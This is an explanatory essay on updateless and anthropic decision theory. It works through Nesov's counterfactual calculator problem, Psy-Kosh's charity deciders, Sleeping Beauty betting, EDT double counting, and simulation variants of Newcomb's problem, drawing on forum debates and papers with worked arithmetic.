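The second row is an exact tie. A commenter who set out the choice this way preferred "odd" out of caution, reasoning that being wrong in a small fraction of worlds is better than an equally small risk of being wrong in nearly all of them.

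### What is at stake

Someone else asked what it means to write an answer on a sheet in a situation that didn't happen. The simplest way to understand this is to treat Omega as a predictor, as in counterfactual mugging. If the calculator had shown "odd", Omega would have predicted what you would tell it to write after seeing "even", and written that on your sheet.

On this reading, an EDT or CDT agent who has seen "even" doesn't care which order she gives. She knows that the calculator didn't show "odd", so her order neither affects her mark nor tells her anything about it. Neither theory therefore yields the obvious answer, "even". You reach that answer only if you care about the sheet in the other situation but judge it by the probabilities you have in this one.

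Either order is free, so the main reason for refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging doesn't apply here. An EDT or CDT agent who could choose her order before using the calculator would choose "odd". Afterwards, she has no reason to change it and no strong reason to keep it.

The case for "even" looks worse if Omega asks you in both situations. After seeing "odd", you would be 99% sure that Q is odd and would have "odd" written on the sheet in the situation where the calculator showed "even". Each sheet would then have the opposite of what the calculator showed in that situation, and would be right only 1% of the time.

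One commenter illustrated the symmetry by supposing that Fermi and von Neumann had worked out the answer long ago and locked it in a safe. Nothing in either situation can change that answer, yet each version of you is confident that the other is wrong about it. Another commenter used timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's forerunner of FDT, to reach "odd". By that reasoning, if the two versions of you make mirror-image choices, you should let the other version keep "odd" so that it lets you keep "even".

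### Omega's rule

So far we have assumed that Omega asks its question whenever the calculator shows "even", whether or not that is correct, but Nesov's story doesn't say so. The commenter nshepperd suggested going back to the moment before you use the calculator and listing the rules Omega might be following. The right order depends on which rule it follows.

Imagine 100 pupils in separate rooms, each with the same formula and the same kind of calculator. For simplicity, suppose that exactly 99 get the right reading and one gets the wrong one. Omega chooses one of the two readings and puts its question to one or more pupils who got that reading. It then writes the answer they choose on the sheet of everyone who got the other reading.

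A pupil can copy her own answer across, in which case all 100 sheets end up with the reading that Omega chose. Or she can order the opposite answer, which leaves the other sheets as they were. Let p be the probability that Omega asks on the side where the calculator is right. You calculate it separately for each parity of Q and then average:

p = 0.5 × P(Omega asks on the "even" side | Q is even) + 0.5 × P(Omega asks on the "odd" side | Q is odd).

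If the pupils copy, all the sheets are right with probability p, and otherwise all of them are wrong. If they leave the other sheets alone, 99 of the 100 are right. Copying is therefore better on average only if p is above 0.99.

| Omega's rule | p | Right readings among the pupils asked | Best order after seeing "even" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask everyone who saw "even", whatever the truth | 0.5 | 99% | "odd" |
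| Draw one pupil at random and ask her | 0.99 | 99% | either |
| Ask only where the calculator is right | 1 | 100% | "even" |
| Ask only where the calculator is wrong | 0 | 0% | "odd" |

If Omega asks only in cases where the calculator is wrong, a pupil who knows this rule learns from being asked that her own answer is wrong. If she can still change it, she should, and then all 100 sheets will be right.

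If you don't know the rule, you can average p over the rules you think possible. Suppose Omega either tossed a coin to decide which reading to ask about, so p is 0.5, or checked which reading was right, so p is 1. If your prior probability that it checked is c, copying is right with probability 0.5 + 0.5c, so it beats leaving the other sheets alone only if c is above 98%.

The commenters disagreed partly about how the other situation comes about. One suggested that you should order "even" if Omega only changes the display, and "odd" if it repairs a fault inside the calculator. That seems right, because a display that Omega has altered by hand is no longer evidence about Q, so you can rely on your own reading. If Omega has repaired a fault, "odd" is the correct answer.

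Nesov meant neither. He later clarified that the order applies in every possible world where the calculator showed "odd" on its own, not in one world that Omega picked out or altered.

### Why p is not the calculator's 99%

Many commenters inferred from "my reading is 99% likely to be right" that "Omega is 99% likely to be asking on the right side". Both are true when Omega picks a pupil at random, but only the first is true when it asks everyone who saw "even".

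Suppose there are two classes of 100 pupils, one with an even formula and one with an odd formula. Omega asks every pupil who saw "even", which means 99 pupils in the first class and one in the second. Since 99 of these 100 pupils have the right reading, each should be 99% sure that her formula is even. But the 99 who are right control only one sheet between them, while the one who is wrong controls 99. If they all copy "even" onto the sheets they control, the first class has 100 right answers and the second has none.

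The calculator's 99% accuracy is an average over readings, whereas p is an average over formulas. Omega asks on the correct side for one of the two formulas and on the wrong side for the other, so p is 0.5.

The two figures would agree again if Omega asked only one of the pupils who saw "even" in each class. Being asked would then itself be evidence about Q, because Omega would be choosing from 99 such pupils in the first class but only one in the second. A pupil who knew this would lower her confidence that Q is even to 50%. She would still order "odd", since copying corrects one sheet if Q is even and spoils 99 if it is odd.

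Another commenter counted 10,000 repetitions with different formulas. The order applies to the cases where the calculator shows "odd", which are 50 cases where Q is even and 4,950 where Q is odd. Someone objected that you can't count both the even and the odd cases as if they all existed, because any given Q has the same parity in every possible world.

Nesov replied that when you don't know which possibilities are real, you have to consider some that may turn out to be impossible. You do this whenever you make a decision, because you have to work out what would follow from each act before you choose, even though you will perform only one. His reply is convincing, at least for a formula you can't evaluate. The obvious argument for "even" also depends on treating both parities as possible, since otherwise the calculator's reading would not be evidence.

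### What the question tells you about your own answer

Omega has also just mentioned a situation in which the calculator gave a different reading. Whether this should make you doubt your own answer again depends on Omega's rule for choosing which situation to describe. If Omega always describes the opposite of what you saw, its question is no evidence about Q, and you should remain 99% sure that Q is even. But if Omega ran the calculator a second time, intending to tell you the result whatever it was, then "odd" is a second reading, as reliable as the first. The two readings cancel out, and you should be 50% sure that Q is even.

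One commenter considered someone who thinks these two rules equally likely to begin with. A second reading would contradict the first only if exactly one of them was wrong, which has a probability of

0.99 × 0.01 + 0.01 × 0.99 = 1.98%.

An Omega that always describes the opposite was certain to say "odd", so hearing "odd" lowers the probability that Omega took a second reading from 50% to about 1.9% (the commenter put it at 1%). Your confidence that Q is even falls only from 99% to about 98%.

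So you don't need to change your answer, even if you think Omega may well have taken an independent reading. When Omega contradicts a reliable calculator, the most likely explanation is that Omega was always going to contradict it.

### What a problem may hold fixed

The longest argument in the discussion was between Nesov and a commenter called FAWS. FAWS calculated that copying is right 99% of the time, as often as leaving the other sheets alone. Nesov calculated that copying is right 50% of the time.

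FAWS compared the problem to an urn with 99 white balls and one black one, where you want as many white balls as possible. Before you draw a ball, you can choose to turn all the balls the colour of the one you are about to draw. If you don't, you have 99 white balls. If you do, you have a 99% chance of getting 100 and a 1% chance of getting none, which is also 99 on average.

FAWS and Nesov reached different figures because they meant different things by copying. FAWS meant that Omega writes whatever the calculator shows in the world Omega visits, which could have been "odd". Nesov meant that Omega writes "even" on every sheet, because in his story the calculator shows "even" in the world where Omega appears.

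FAWS objected that Nesov was misapplying UDT by treating the "even" reading as a fixed part of the problem while refusing to update on it. An updateless agent can avoid updating on an observation only because it also considers the cases in which it would have observed something else. An agent that leaves those cases out has to update.

FAWS supported this with a second urn. The balls in it are either 90% red and 10% blue or the other way round, and you think both equally likely. You draw a red ball and put it back. You may now draw again, gaining 1 if the second ball has the same colour and losing 2 if it doesn't. If you take it as given that the first ball was red, but still think the two mixtures equally likely, drawing again looks bad:

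0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5.

If you update on the red ball, your chance of drawing a second one is 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, and drawing again is worth

0.82 × 1 − 0.18 × 2 = 0.46.

Someone who made a plan before the first draw, allowing for either colour, would also get 0.46. So leaving out the cases where the first ball was blue gives the wrong answer if you don't also update.

Nesov answered that you have to leave something out. If you could never take part of a story as given, you couldn't discuss one thought experiment without calculating expected utility over all possible ones. So you choose a boundary that contains every relevant possibility and compare plans within it. In his view, the error is to update on something your decision controls. You can safely ignore whatever lies outside the boundary if your plan has no effects there.

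FAWS agreed that a problem needs a boundary, but argued that you must update on whatever fact you use to draw it. FAWS proposed testing this update by comparing your result with that of an updateless analysis that doesn't take the fact for granted. If both recommend the same thing, you were allowed to update.

Their dispute is easier to settle if you ask how likely Omega was to put its question on the "even" side. You can take a fact as given without updating on it if it was equally likely in every state of the world. The same condition lets you ignore the protocol when you receive a message. Under the rule that gives Nesov his 50%, Omega is certain to ask on the "even" side regardless of Q's parity, so he can leave the probabilities of "even" and "odd" at 1/2.

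Under FAWS's rule, Omega visits a random world. It then asks on the "even" side 99% of the time if Q is even and 1% of the time if Q is odd, so the side it asks on is strong evidence about Q. Similarly, the red ball was strong evidence about which urn it came from, because it was nine times as likely to come from the mostly red one.

Each of them therefore calculated correctly, but under a different assumption about which worlds Omega visits. FAWS nearly said this when granting that the chance that Q is even is 50% if Omega visits only worlds where the calculator shows "even". They might have agreed with each other much sooner if the original story had stated which worlds Omega visits.

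### McAllister's formal version

McAllister, who had written out the formulas for UDT, also worked through this problem. In McAllister's first version there are 100 possible worlds, and the calculator is right in 99 of them. A plan is worth the number of worlds in which the sheet is right. The agent thinks Omega is equally likely to ask where the calculator is right and where it is wrong, so the two plans are worth

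Copy: 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50

Order the opposite: 0.5 × 99 + 0.5 × 99 = 99.

Nesov didn't see where the 0.5 came from, since the calculator is right in 99% of the worlds where it shows "even". McAllister answered that the problem involves two kinds of probability. One is the share of worlds in which something is true, such as the 99% in which the calculator is right. The other is the agent's uncertainty about something that is the same in all 100 worlds, such as whether Q is even.

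If Q is even, the 99 correct calculators show "even", so Omega asks its question at those calculators. If Q is odd, only the faulty calculator shows "even", so Omega asks at that one. The chance that Omega asks where the calculator is right is therefore the chance that Q is even, which is 1/2. This is the same quantity as p in the example of the pupils, and it is why someone can be right about the 99% and still give the wrong order.

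Nesov also disliked representing possible worlds as separate programs, because a single program could run all the others. McAllister then rewrote the problem with one program that has many possible histories. The calculator shows "even" in half of them by probability, and whether it is right doesn't depend on what it shows. The chance of a right answer is now

Order "even": 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.50

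Order "odd": 0.5 × 0.99 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.99.

In each line, the first term covers histories where the calculator shows "even" and the second covers histories where it shows "odd". The results are the same as before. McAllister saw advantages in both versions.

### Observational and logical knowledge

Nesov thought the updateless calculation was correct but that it didn't explain much. After reading the display, you feel that you know Q is even. He wanted to understand why you can use this knowledge for your own sheet but not for the other one.

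He contrasted observational knowledge, which you get by looking at a display, with logical knowledge, which you get by thinking something through. People usually assume that logical knowledge applies everywhere. If you have worked out that 12 is even, you can rely on that fact when you think about what would have happened if you had missed your train.

McAllister doubted that the two kinds of knowledge differ, and asked whether anything would change if you replaced the formula with a coin sealed in a box and the calculator with a scanner that is right 99% of the time. Nesov said nothing would change. He had chosen a formula only to compare the two kinds.

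McAllister then argued that all knowledge is like reading a display. To check that 2 + 2 is even, you might picture two pairs of dots and match them up, but that relies on your brain, which is also an imperfect calculator. If another version of you had got a different answer from the same mental process, you would want that version's sheet to show the answer it got. Nesov partly agreed, but pointed out that you need some method of reasoning even to think about your own mistakes. When you use that method, you are carrying it out, not observing its result. He didn't know how to reconcile the two views.

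McAllister's conclusion is hard to accept for 2 + 2, and the updateless calculation doesn't support it if you were sure of the answer beforehand. Let e be your probability that Q is even before you use the calculator. Ordering "even" improves the sheet with probability 0.01e and spoils it with probability 0.99(1 − e), so ordering "even" is better if e is above 0.99. You are already far surer than that about 2 + 2, so you should correct any sheet that says "odd".

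So when you learned something matters more than whether you learned it by looking or by thinking. Anything you knew before the two situations diverged applies to both, but what you learned from the display applies only to the situation where the display showed it.

Another commenter suggested a different distinction, that you can imagine the calculator showing something else, because its errors are a matter of chance, but not Q having a different parity, because that is a necessary fact. Nesov replied that Omega could still offer to write an answer in every possible world where Q is odd. If there are no such worlds, Omega keeps its promise by doing nothing. You would order "odd", however sure you were that Q is even. The worlds where the calculator shows "odd" are nearly the same case, since by your prior probabilities Q is odd in 99% of them.

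The same commenter concluded that Omega added only confusion to the problem, and compared bringing it into decision theory to using GoTo statements in a program, which programmers avoid because they make code hard to follow. This is a little unfair, because the answer depends on Omega's rule, and at least some of the confusion came from leaving that rule out.

### A proof in place of the calculator

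Nesov also proposed a more extreme version called Counterfactual Proof. You find that Q is even, using a method that is wrong only once in a trillion times. In the situation Omega describes, you have only an old calculator that is wrong one time in ten, and it shows "odd". Nesov says the updateless answer is still "odd".

The numbers support this, absurd as it sounds, if Omega's rule is again to ask about the other sheet whatever the truth. Suppose chance determined which method you had. Of the cases where you had the old calculator, it shows "odd" and Q is odd in 45%, and it shows "odd" and Q is even in 5%. Ordering "odd" is therefore right in nine out of ten of the cases that your order covers. The reliability of your own method doesn't affect this result, because Omega acts on what you would say after that method gave "even", including when Q is odd and the method would almost never have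 given that answer.

A method that can never be wrong makes the rule harder to state. If Q is odd, you can't find a valid proof that it is even, so you would never get to give Omega an order. Omega might still work out how you would respond if you were somehow convinced by such a proof, and write that. In that case "odd" remains the better order. But if Omega carries out only orders that you could really have given, your order takes effect only when Q is even, and "even" is always right. Nesov avoids this by assuming that you can never be absolutely certain of a proof.

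The counterfactual mugging in *Should logical probabilities be updateless too* also requires you to stick to your plan after seeing a proof, but doing so costs you money. Here, you lose nothing by ordering "odd" after proving that Q is even, and you can still believe your proof and leave "even" on your own sheet.

A commenter asked about a machine that searches for proofs instead. You type in "Q is even", planning to wait five minutes and then guess. After four minutes the display changes from "Working" to "Proven". Omega then asks what it should write in the situation where the machine was still working after five minutes.

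Here you can safely order "even". Suppose the machine disproves false statements as quickly as it proves true ones. If it is still working after five minutes, you have learned nothing about Q, and a guess would be right half the time. Ordering "even" does at least as well. It is right half the time if Omega also carries out your order in worlds where Q is odd, and always right if Omega carries it out only where a proof exists. Your order also ignores no evidence, whereas with the old calculator it would have overruled an answer of "odd".

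## When the number of people asked depends on the world

In the calculator problem, the best answer depended on whether Omega asked one pupil or everyone who saw "even". The number of people asked can also depend on the world. If more people get a question when a coin lands tails than when it lands heads, then getting the question is evidence that it landed tails.

A LessWrong user called Psy-Kosh devised a simple example in 2009, and the forum post *solve psykoshs nonanthropic problem* restates it. Ten people who all want to raise money for charity go into separate rooms, and a host tosses a fair coin. On tails he makes nine of them "deciders", and on heads only one, in each case at random. He tells each person whether she is a decider, but not how many others there are. Each decider then says "yea" or "nay", and the host donates:

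| Deciders' answers | Tails (nine deciders) | Heads (one decider) |
|---|---|---|
| All say "yea" | $1,000 | $100 |
| All say "nay" | $700 | $700 |
| They disagree | $0 | impossible |

If the ten could agree on an answer beforehand, they would choose "nay". It always raises $700, while "yea" raises

0.5 × $1,000 + 0.5 × $100 = $550.

Now you learn that you are a decider. The chance of this was 9/10 on tails and 1/10 on heads, so tails is now 90% likely. If the other deciders answer as you do, "yea" seems to be worth

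0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $100 = $910.

That is more than $700, and every other decider can make the same calculation.

Psy-Kosh simplified a puzzle from Yudkowsky's *Outlawing Anthropics*, in which the people asked are copies of you in coloured rooms. *Reflective consistency, randomized decisions, and the dangers of unrealistic thought experiments* points out that the same conflict arises without copies. Psy-Kosh's version also has no predictor or memory loss.

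### One donation counted nine times

The 90% figure is correct. Suppose the group plays 20 games and the coin lands tails in ten of them. The games with tails have 90 deciders in total and the games with heads have ten, so 90% of the deciders are in a game with tails.

If they all say "yea", the host donates $1,000 ten times and $100 ten times, for a total of $11,000, or $550 per game. You get $910 only if you average over the 100 deciders instead of the 20 games. That counts each $1,000 donation nine times, for a total of $91,000, although the charity receives $11,000.

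One commenter explains the mistake through a member of the group called Charlie, who uses the $910 to argue for "yea" before the game starts. Charlie has forgotten the games in which he won't be a decider. In those games heads is 90% likely, and a "yea" from the others is worth only

0.9 × $100 + 0.1 × $1,000 = $190.

Charlie is a decider half the time, so the plan is worth the average of $910 and $190, which is $550 again. Compared with "nay", it gains $210 when he is a decider and loses $510 when he isn't.

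The $910 would be the right figure if only one person chose in every game. Another commenter gives each decider a rock and lets an outsider choose for the whole group after opening one door at random. If she sees a rock, she should say "yea", which really is worth $910, and otherwise she should say "nay". This plan is worth

0.5 × $910 + 0.5 × $700 = $805.

But if a host always leads the outsider to somebody with a rock, she learns nothing about the coin from seeing the rock. "Yea" is then worth $550, so she should say "nay".

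Updating on an observation agrees with the best advance plan only if, among other things, at most one decider in any world makes that observation. The outsider meets this condition, but the deciders don't, because when the coin lands tails, nine of them learn the same thing and act on it.

### What a decider should do

An EDT agent who is sure that the deciders will all answer alike compares $910 with $700 and says "yea". A CDT agent holds the other answers fixed. Let r be her probability that any other deciders all say "yea", and suppose that otherwise they all say "nay". Her two answers are worth

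"Yea": $10 + r × $900

"Nay": $70 + (1 − r) × $630.

She says "yea" if r is above about 45%. So if she trusts the others to keep to "nay", she keeps to it too.

A UDT agent says "nay" because she compares $550 with $700 and never uses the 90%. *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024) supports this approach for teams and AI agents, arguing that they should judge each choice by its effect on advance utility, even when they control only the decision in front of them. Psy-Kosh's ten people are a team in this sense, since they all want the charity to get as much as possible.

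The post that restates the problem asks what is wrong with the other calculation, and doesn't count citing UDT as an answer. One commenter replied that you might as well ask what is wrong with refusing to pay in counterfactual mugging. But the case for following the advance plan is stronger here than in counterfactual mugging, where you know that the coin didn't land the way that would have rewarded you. In this problem the coin may well have landed heads, and then a sole decider who says "yea" costs the charity $600.

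Another proposal keeps the 90% but divides responsibility for the outcome. On tails you are one of nine deciders, so you count only a ninth of the donation:

"Yea": 0.9 × $1,000/9 + 0.1 × $100 = $110

"Nay": 0.9 × $700/9 + 0.1 × $700 = $140.

These are a fifth of the advance values, because there are five deciders on average. It is odd to say that each of nine deciders controls only a ninth of the donation, because any one of them can reduce it from $1,000 to nothing by disagreeing. Dividing by nine would be easy to justify if the host instead picked one of the nine answers at random and followed it. When the philosopher Nick Bostrom suggested dividing responsibility in the original puzzle, Yudkowsky's first reaction was distaste. Dividing responsibility gives the right answer, but it looks as if someone chose the method for that reason.

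A more drastic proposal is to give up the 90%. According to *Reflective consistency*, a blogger called Ape in the coat resolved the conflict by abandoning standard probability theory. That seems unnecessary, since the outsider who opens a door at random needs the 90% to make the best choice.

### Sleeping Beauty

Philosophers usually discuss these questions through the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her only on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads?

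"Halfers" say 1/2, because she always knew she would wake at least once and so has learned nothing new. "Thirders" say 1/3, because over many repetitions only a third of her awakenings follow heads. They disagree about self-locating belief, or belief about who you are, where you are or what time it is.

Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, tries to settle what Beauty should do without settling what she should believe. Each time she wakes, she can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If she pays x pounds and wants the largest total profit, the plan of buying is worth

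0.5 × 2(1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 1 − 1.5x,

so she should buy below £2/3. If she treats the two awakenings as different people and cares about their average profit, buying is worth

0.5 × (1 − x) − 0.5 × x = 0.5 − x,

so she should buy only below £1/2. Two Beauties can therefore agree about the coin and the awakenings but pay different prices because they value different things. Armstrong finds that a selfish Beauty may have either limit, depending on what she counts as herself.

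His anthropic decision theory uses the coin's ordinary probability, 1/2, and what he calls self-confirming linkings. A linking is a restriction on how two agents' choices can combine, such as "we will both choose the same". It is self-confirming if the agents make it true by believing it. An agent following the theory looks for self-confirming linkings that the other agents would also accept, then maximises expected utility given the linking. Psy-Kosh's deciders can accept "we will all answer alike". They then compare $550 for "yea" with $700 for "nay", and say "nay".

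A causal decision theorist can object that the linking brings in EDT's way of reasoning without an argument for it. Armstrong replies that such a theorist would still want other people, including her own future copies, to reason this way. He doesn't claim that his theory is ideal. The theory also needs a fair way to divide the gains when agents want different things, and he leaves that open. This gap doesn't matter for Psy-Kosh's problem, but the theory doesn't determine how confident of tails a decider should be.

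Conitzer (2015) shows in *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* that finding which beliefs make the most money is an unreliable way to work out the right probability. In one of his examples, Beauty wakes three times, whatever happens, and presses Left or Right each time. She gets $200 if she never presses Right, $300 if she presses it once, nothing if she presses it twice and $100 if she presses it three times.

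If she believes that she presses the same button on the other two days, then whichever button that is, pressing Right today earns her $100 more than pressing Left. A CDT agent therefore presses Right every time and ends up with $100, when she could have had $200 by always pressing Left. She gets less because at each awakening she treats her choices on the other days as fixed. The problem involves no coin, and nobody disputes her probabilities.

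Conitzer then considers "additive" games, in which each choice adds its own amount to the total and doesn't affect later awakenings. He proves that a CDT thirder always maximises her expected total in these games, while a CDT halfer sometimes doesn't. With the coupon, for example, the thirder buys at any price below £2/3, which maximises her expected total, but the halfer turns down profitable coupons that cost between £1/2 and £2/3. Psy-Kosh's game isn't additive, because nine answers determine one donation.

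### When EDT counts the same evidence twice

An EDT agent who is a thirder makes a different mistake with the coupon. She gives tails a probability of 2/3 and also reasons that, on tails, buying one coupon means buying two. She values buying at

2/3 × 2(1 − x) − 1/3 × x = 4/3 − 5x/3,

so she pays up to £0.80. The extra awakening has raised her probability of tails and also doubled what she expects to win on tails.

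A bookmaker can exploit this. On Sunday, when Beauty still gives tails a probability of 1/2, he offers her a bet that pays 65p on heads and costs 60p on tails. She accepts, then buys a 75p coupon each time she wakes, and loses 10p however the coin lands. On heads, she wins 65p on the bet and loses 75p on one coupon. On tails, she loses 60p on the bet and makes 50p on two coupons.

The error is much larger in a calculator problem that involves copies. At first, you think a mathematical statement is equally likely to be true or false. Then a calculator that is right 99% of the time shows "true". You may now bet on the statement, winning $1 if it is true and losing $1,000 if it is false. At 99% confidence, the bet loses $9.01 on average.

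Now suppose that the universe is so large that it contains 100 copies of you, each with the same choice and her own calculator. You care about the total that all the copies win, and everyone who sees "true" decides as you do. If the statement is true, about 99 of them see "true", and if it is false, about one does. An EDT agent who has updated on her reading values betting at

0.99 × 99 × $1 − 0.01 × 1 × $1,000 = $88.01.

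She bets. The reading has made "true" 99 times as likely as "false" in her beliefs, and there are also 99 times as many copies betting with her if the statement is true. She therefore weighs a win against a loss at

99 × 99 = 9,801 to 1,

as if she were 99.99% sure. But if you value the plan in advance, it is worth

0.5 × 99 × $1 − 0.5 × 1 × $1,000 = −$450.50.

You should accept odds of up to 99 to 1, because the number of copies counts only once here. Counting it twice would be like multiplying an updated probability by the share of worlds affected in Counterfactual Calculation, which uses the same reading twice.

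The double counting also depends on which copies you leave out. Suppose the copies who see "false" follow your example by betting against the statement on the same terms. Then 99 people win $1 and one loses $1,000, whether the statement is true or false. The group loses $901, so the EDT agent refuses to bet.

You could remove one of the two counts by following CDT. You would update on the reading but consider only your own bet, which you would refuse at 99% confidence. An EDT agent can't consider only her own bet, because she takes her choice as evidence about what all the similar copies will do. She can instead remove the other count by not updating. She would start from the prior of 50% and weight each possibility by the number of copies who decide with her, which has the effect that updating usually has.

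She could also change how she updates. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (2023) studies CDT paired with a general form of thirding and EDT paired with "generalized double halving". In double halving, she rules out the worlds in which nobody observes what she observes and keeps the prior odds between the rest. Somebody sees "true" whether or not the statement is true, so the odds stay even and the copies are counted once.

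The drawback is that your confidence in a piece of arithmetic then depends on the size of the universe. If you are the only person with a calculator, the same rule makes you 99% sure. *A Dutch Book against Sleeping Beauties Who Are Evidential Decision Theorists* (2017) also describes bets that exploit an EDT agent who halves, although some philosophers had thought that halving might protect such an agent.

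*In defense of anthropically updating EDT* rejects the idea that you should choose your beliefs to suit your decision theory. It argues that thirding and its rivals have their own justifications, and that a poor fit with EDT isn't evidence against any of them. This argument is a good reply to someone who infers from the bet that the calculator's reading shouldn't persuade you. It is less useful to an EDT agent who has to bet, since she still expects in advance to lose by following her rule.

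She can even make herself optimistic by creating copies. Suppose a $10 lottery ticket has a 1% chance of winning $100, and all she cares about is how much goes to charity. She can donate the $10, or she can buy a ticket and, if it wins, create 1,000 copies of herself in exactly the position she is in now. If she is a thirder and plans to do this, her probability that the ticket wins is

(0.01 × 1,001) / (0.01 × 1,001 + 0.99 × 1) = 0.91.

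She values the ticket at $91 and buys it, although the plan gives the charity only $1 on average.

### When you may be the simulation

If Omega predicts you by simulating you, the simulation gets the question too, which can lead even a CDT agent to take one box in Newcomb's problem.

The same idea can change whether an agent pays in counterfactual mugging. Suppose that on heads Omega makes its prediction by simulating you hearing the request. Hearing the request then no longer proves that the coin landed tails, because you could be the simulation. If you care about the real person's money, paying has an expected value of $4,950, the same as committing to pay before the coin toss, so even a CDT agent pays.

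It is tempting to conclude that she should be more willing to pay if Omega runs more simulations. But suppose Omega asks for $101 on tails, pays only $100 on heads, and on heads runs two simulations and follows one of them at random. The plan to pay now loses 50 cents on average. A thirder who hears the request has a 2/3 chance of being a simulation, and if she multiplies this by the full $100, paying looks good:

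2/3 × $100 − 1/3 × $101 = $33.

A CDT agent avoids this mistake, because each simulation has only a 50% chance of being the one that Omega follows. Paying is therefore worth

2/3 × $50 − 1/3 × $101 = −$0.33,

and she refuses. An EDT agent who is a thirder does pay, since if she pays, both simulations pay and the reward is certain on heads. She has counted the second simulation twice, as she did with the second awakening.

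In Newcomb's problem, too, extra simulations make it likelier that you are one but reduce what each can achieve. If Omega runs n of them and follows one at random, a CDT agent who is a thirder calculates:

| Simulations | Chance that you are one | Advantage of taking one box |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | $499,500 |
| 2 | 67% | $333,000 |
| 9 | 90% | $99,900 |
| 99 | 99% | $9,990 |

The advantage is $999,000/(n + 1), which shrinks as n grows but never becomes negative. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that if you can model a predictor as sampling your choices a fixed number of times, the details of the model don't affect which plans satisfy a CDT agent who is a thirder. For example, adding a simulation that the predictor ignores doesn't change her choice.

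Halfers don't have this guarantee. Cooper and colleagues describe a predictor that tosses a coin. On heads it decides at random whether to fill the box, and on tails it simulates you, so it is right 75% of the time. Your chance of being the simulation is 1/4 if you are a halfer and 1/3 if you are a thirder. With the usual prizes, halfers and thirders both take one box.

But suppose the large prize is only $2,500. In advance, taking one box is worth $1,875 and taking both is worth $1,625. The thirder expects to gain by taking one box:

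1/3 × $2,500 − 2/3 × $1,000 = $167.

The halfer expects to lose by it, and takes both:

1/4 × $2,500 − 3/4 × $1,000 = −$125.

All this assumes that a simulation would care about the real person's money and that you could be something inside the predictor. Cooper and colleagues suggest that even if Omega doesn't literally simulate you, you should perhaps identify with its prediction, because the prediction will match what you do. That is hard to accept if Omega works from a table of statistics. A CDT agent who knows that her predictor uses such a table has little reason to think she is inside it, so she can keep taking both boxes.

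### Lucky Omega

*Lucky Omega Problem*, a forum post, describes a case in which Omega runs a copy of you by accident. A Programmer sends Omega a program to play a game. Omega then draws a second program at random from all programs up to a certain length. It gives the Programmer's program the input "YES" if the two programs have the same code and "NO" if they don't. The drawn program always gets "YES".

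The programs then play a version of the prisoner's dilemma, and only the Programmer receives the payoff. Any payoffs in the right order will do to illustrate it, such as these:

| | Drawn program cooperates | Drawn program doesn't |
|---|---|---|
| Programmer's program cooperates | 2 | 0 |
| Programmer's program doesn't | 3 | 1 |

The Programmer is tired of Omega's problems and sends a general-purpose agent that works out how to maximise the Programmer's utility. The agent gets the input "YES". Should it cooperate?

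A CDT agent asks which of the two programs it is. With these payoffs, cooperating adds 2 if it is the drawn program and subtracts 1 if it is the Programmer's, so it should cooperate if the probability that it is the drawn program is above 1/3. According to the post, "YES" is very strong evidence that it is the drawn program, because the drawn program always gets this input and the Programmer's hardly ever does. This overstates the evidence if the agent knows that the Programmer sent it. In that case, Omega hardly ever draws the agent's code either, and when it does, both copies get "YES", so each role has a probability of 1/2, which is still high enough for the agent to cooperate.

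An FDT agent also cooperates, because its procedure fixes what the drawn copy does. The post says that a UDT agent doesn't, because the Programmer would do better to send a program that never cooperates. To see why, compare it with a program that cooperates only on "YES":

| Omega draws | Programmer sends the one that cooperates on "YES" | Programmer sends the one that never cooperates |
|---|---|---|
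| The one that cooperates on "YES" | 2 | 3 |
| The one that never cooperates | 1 | 1 |

If Omega draws any other program, both get "NO" and don't cooperate, so they do equally well. The program that never cooperates is therefore never worse and sometimes better. CDT and FDT agents agree that the Programmer should have sent that program, but they cooperate anyway.

The post's verdict for UDT assumes that a plan is a choice of which program to send, and that choice doesn't change what is in Omega's collection. But in the formula that McAllister wrote out, the agent values a plan by supposing that its procedure carries it out, including in any copy Omega draws. If the procedure returns "cooperate" on "YES", the Programmer gets 2 instead of 1 whenever Omega draws the agent's code, so on this reading a UDT agent cooperates too. The post recognises a similar argument, which it calls the logical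 approach, that many programs in the collection reason as the agent does and the Programmer does better on average if they all cooperate.

One commenter thought the post's answer for UDT was right and saw nothing strange in it. Another said the agent can maximise utility with or without updating on "YES", and that no further fact settles which it should do. The second commenter preferred to update and cooperate, because the Programmer could have sent a program that never cooperates and chose not to.
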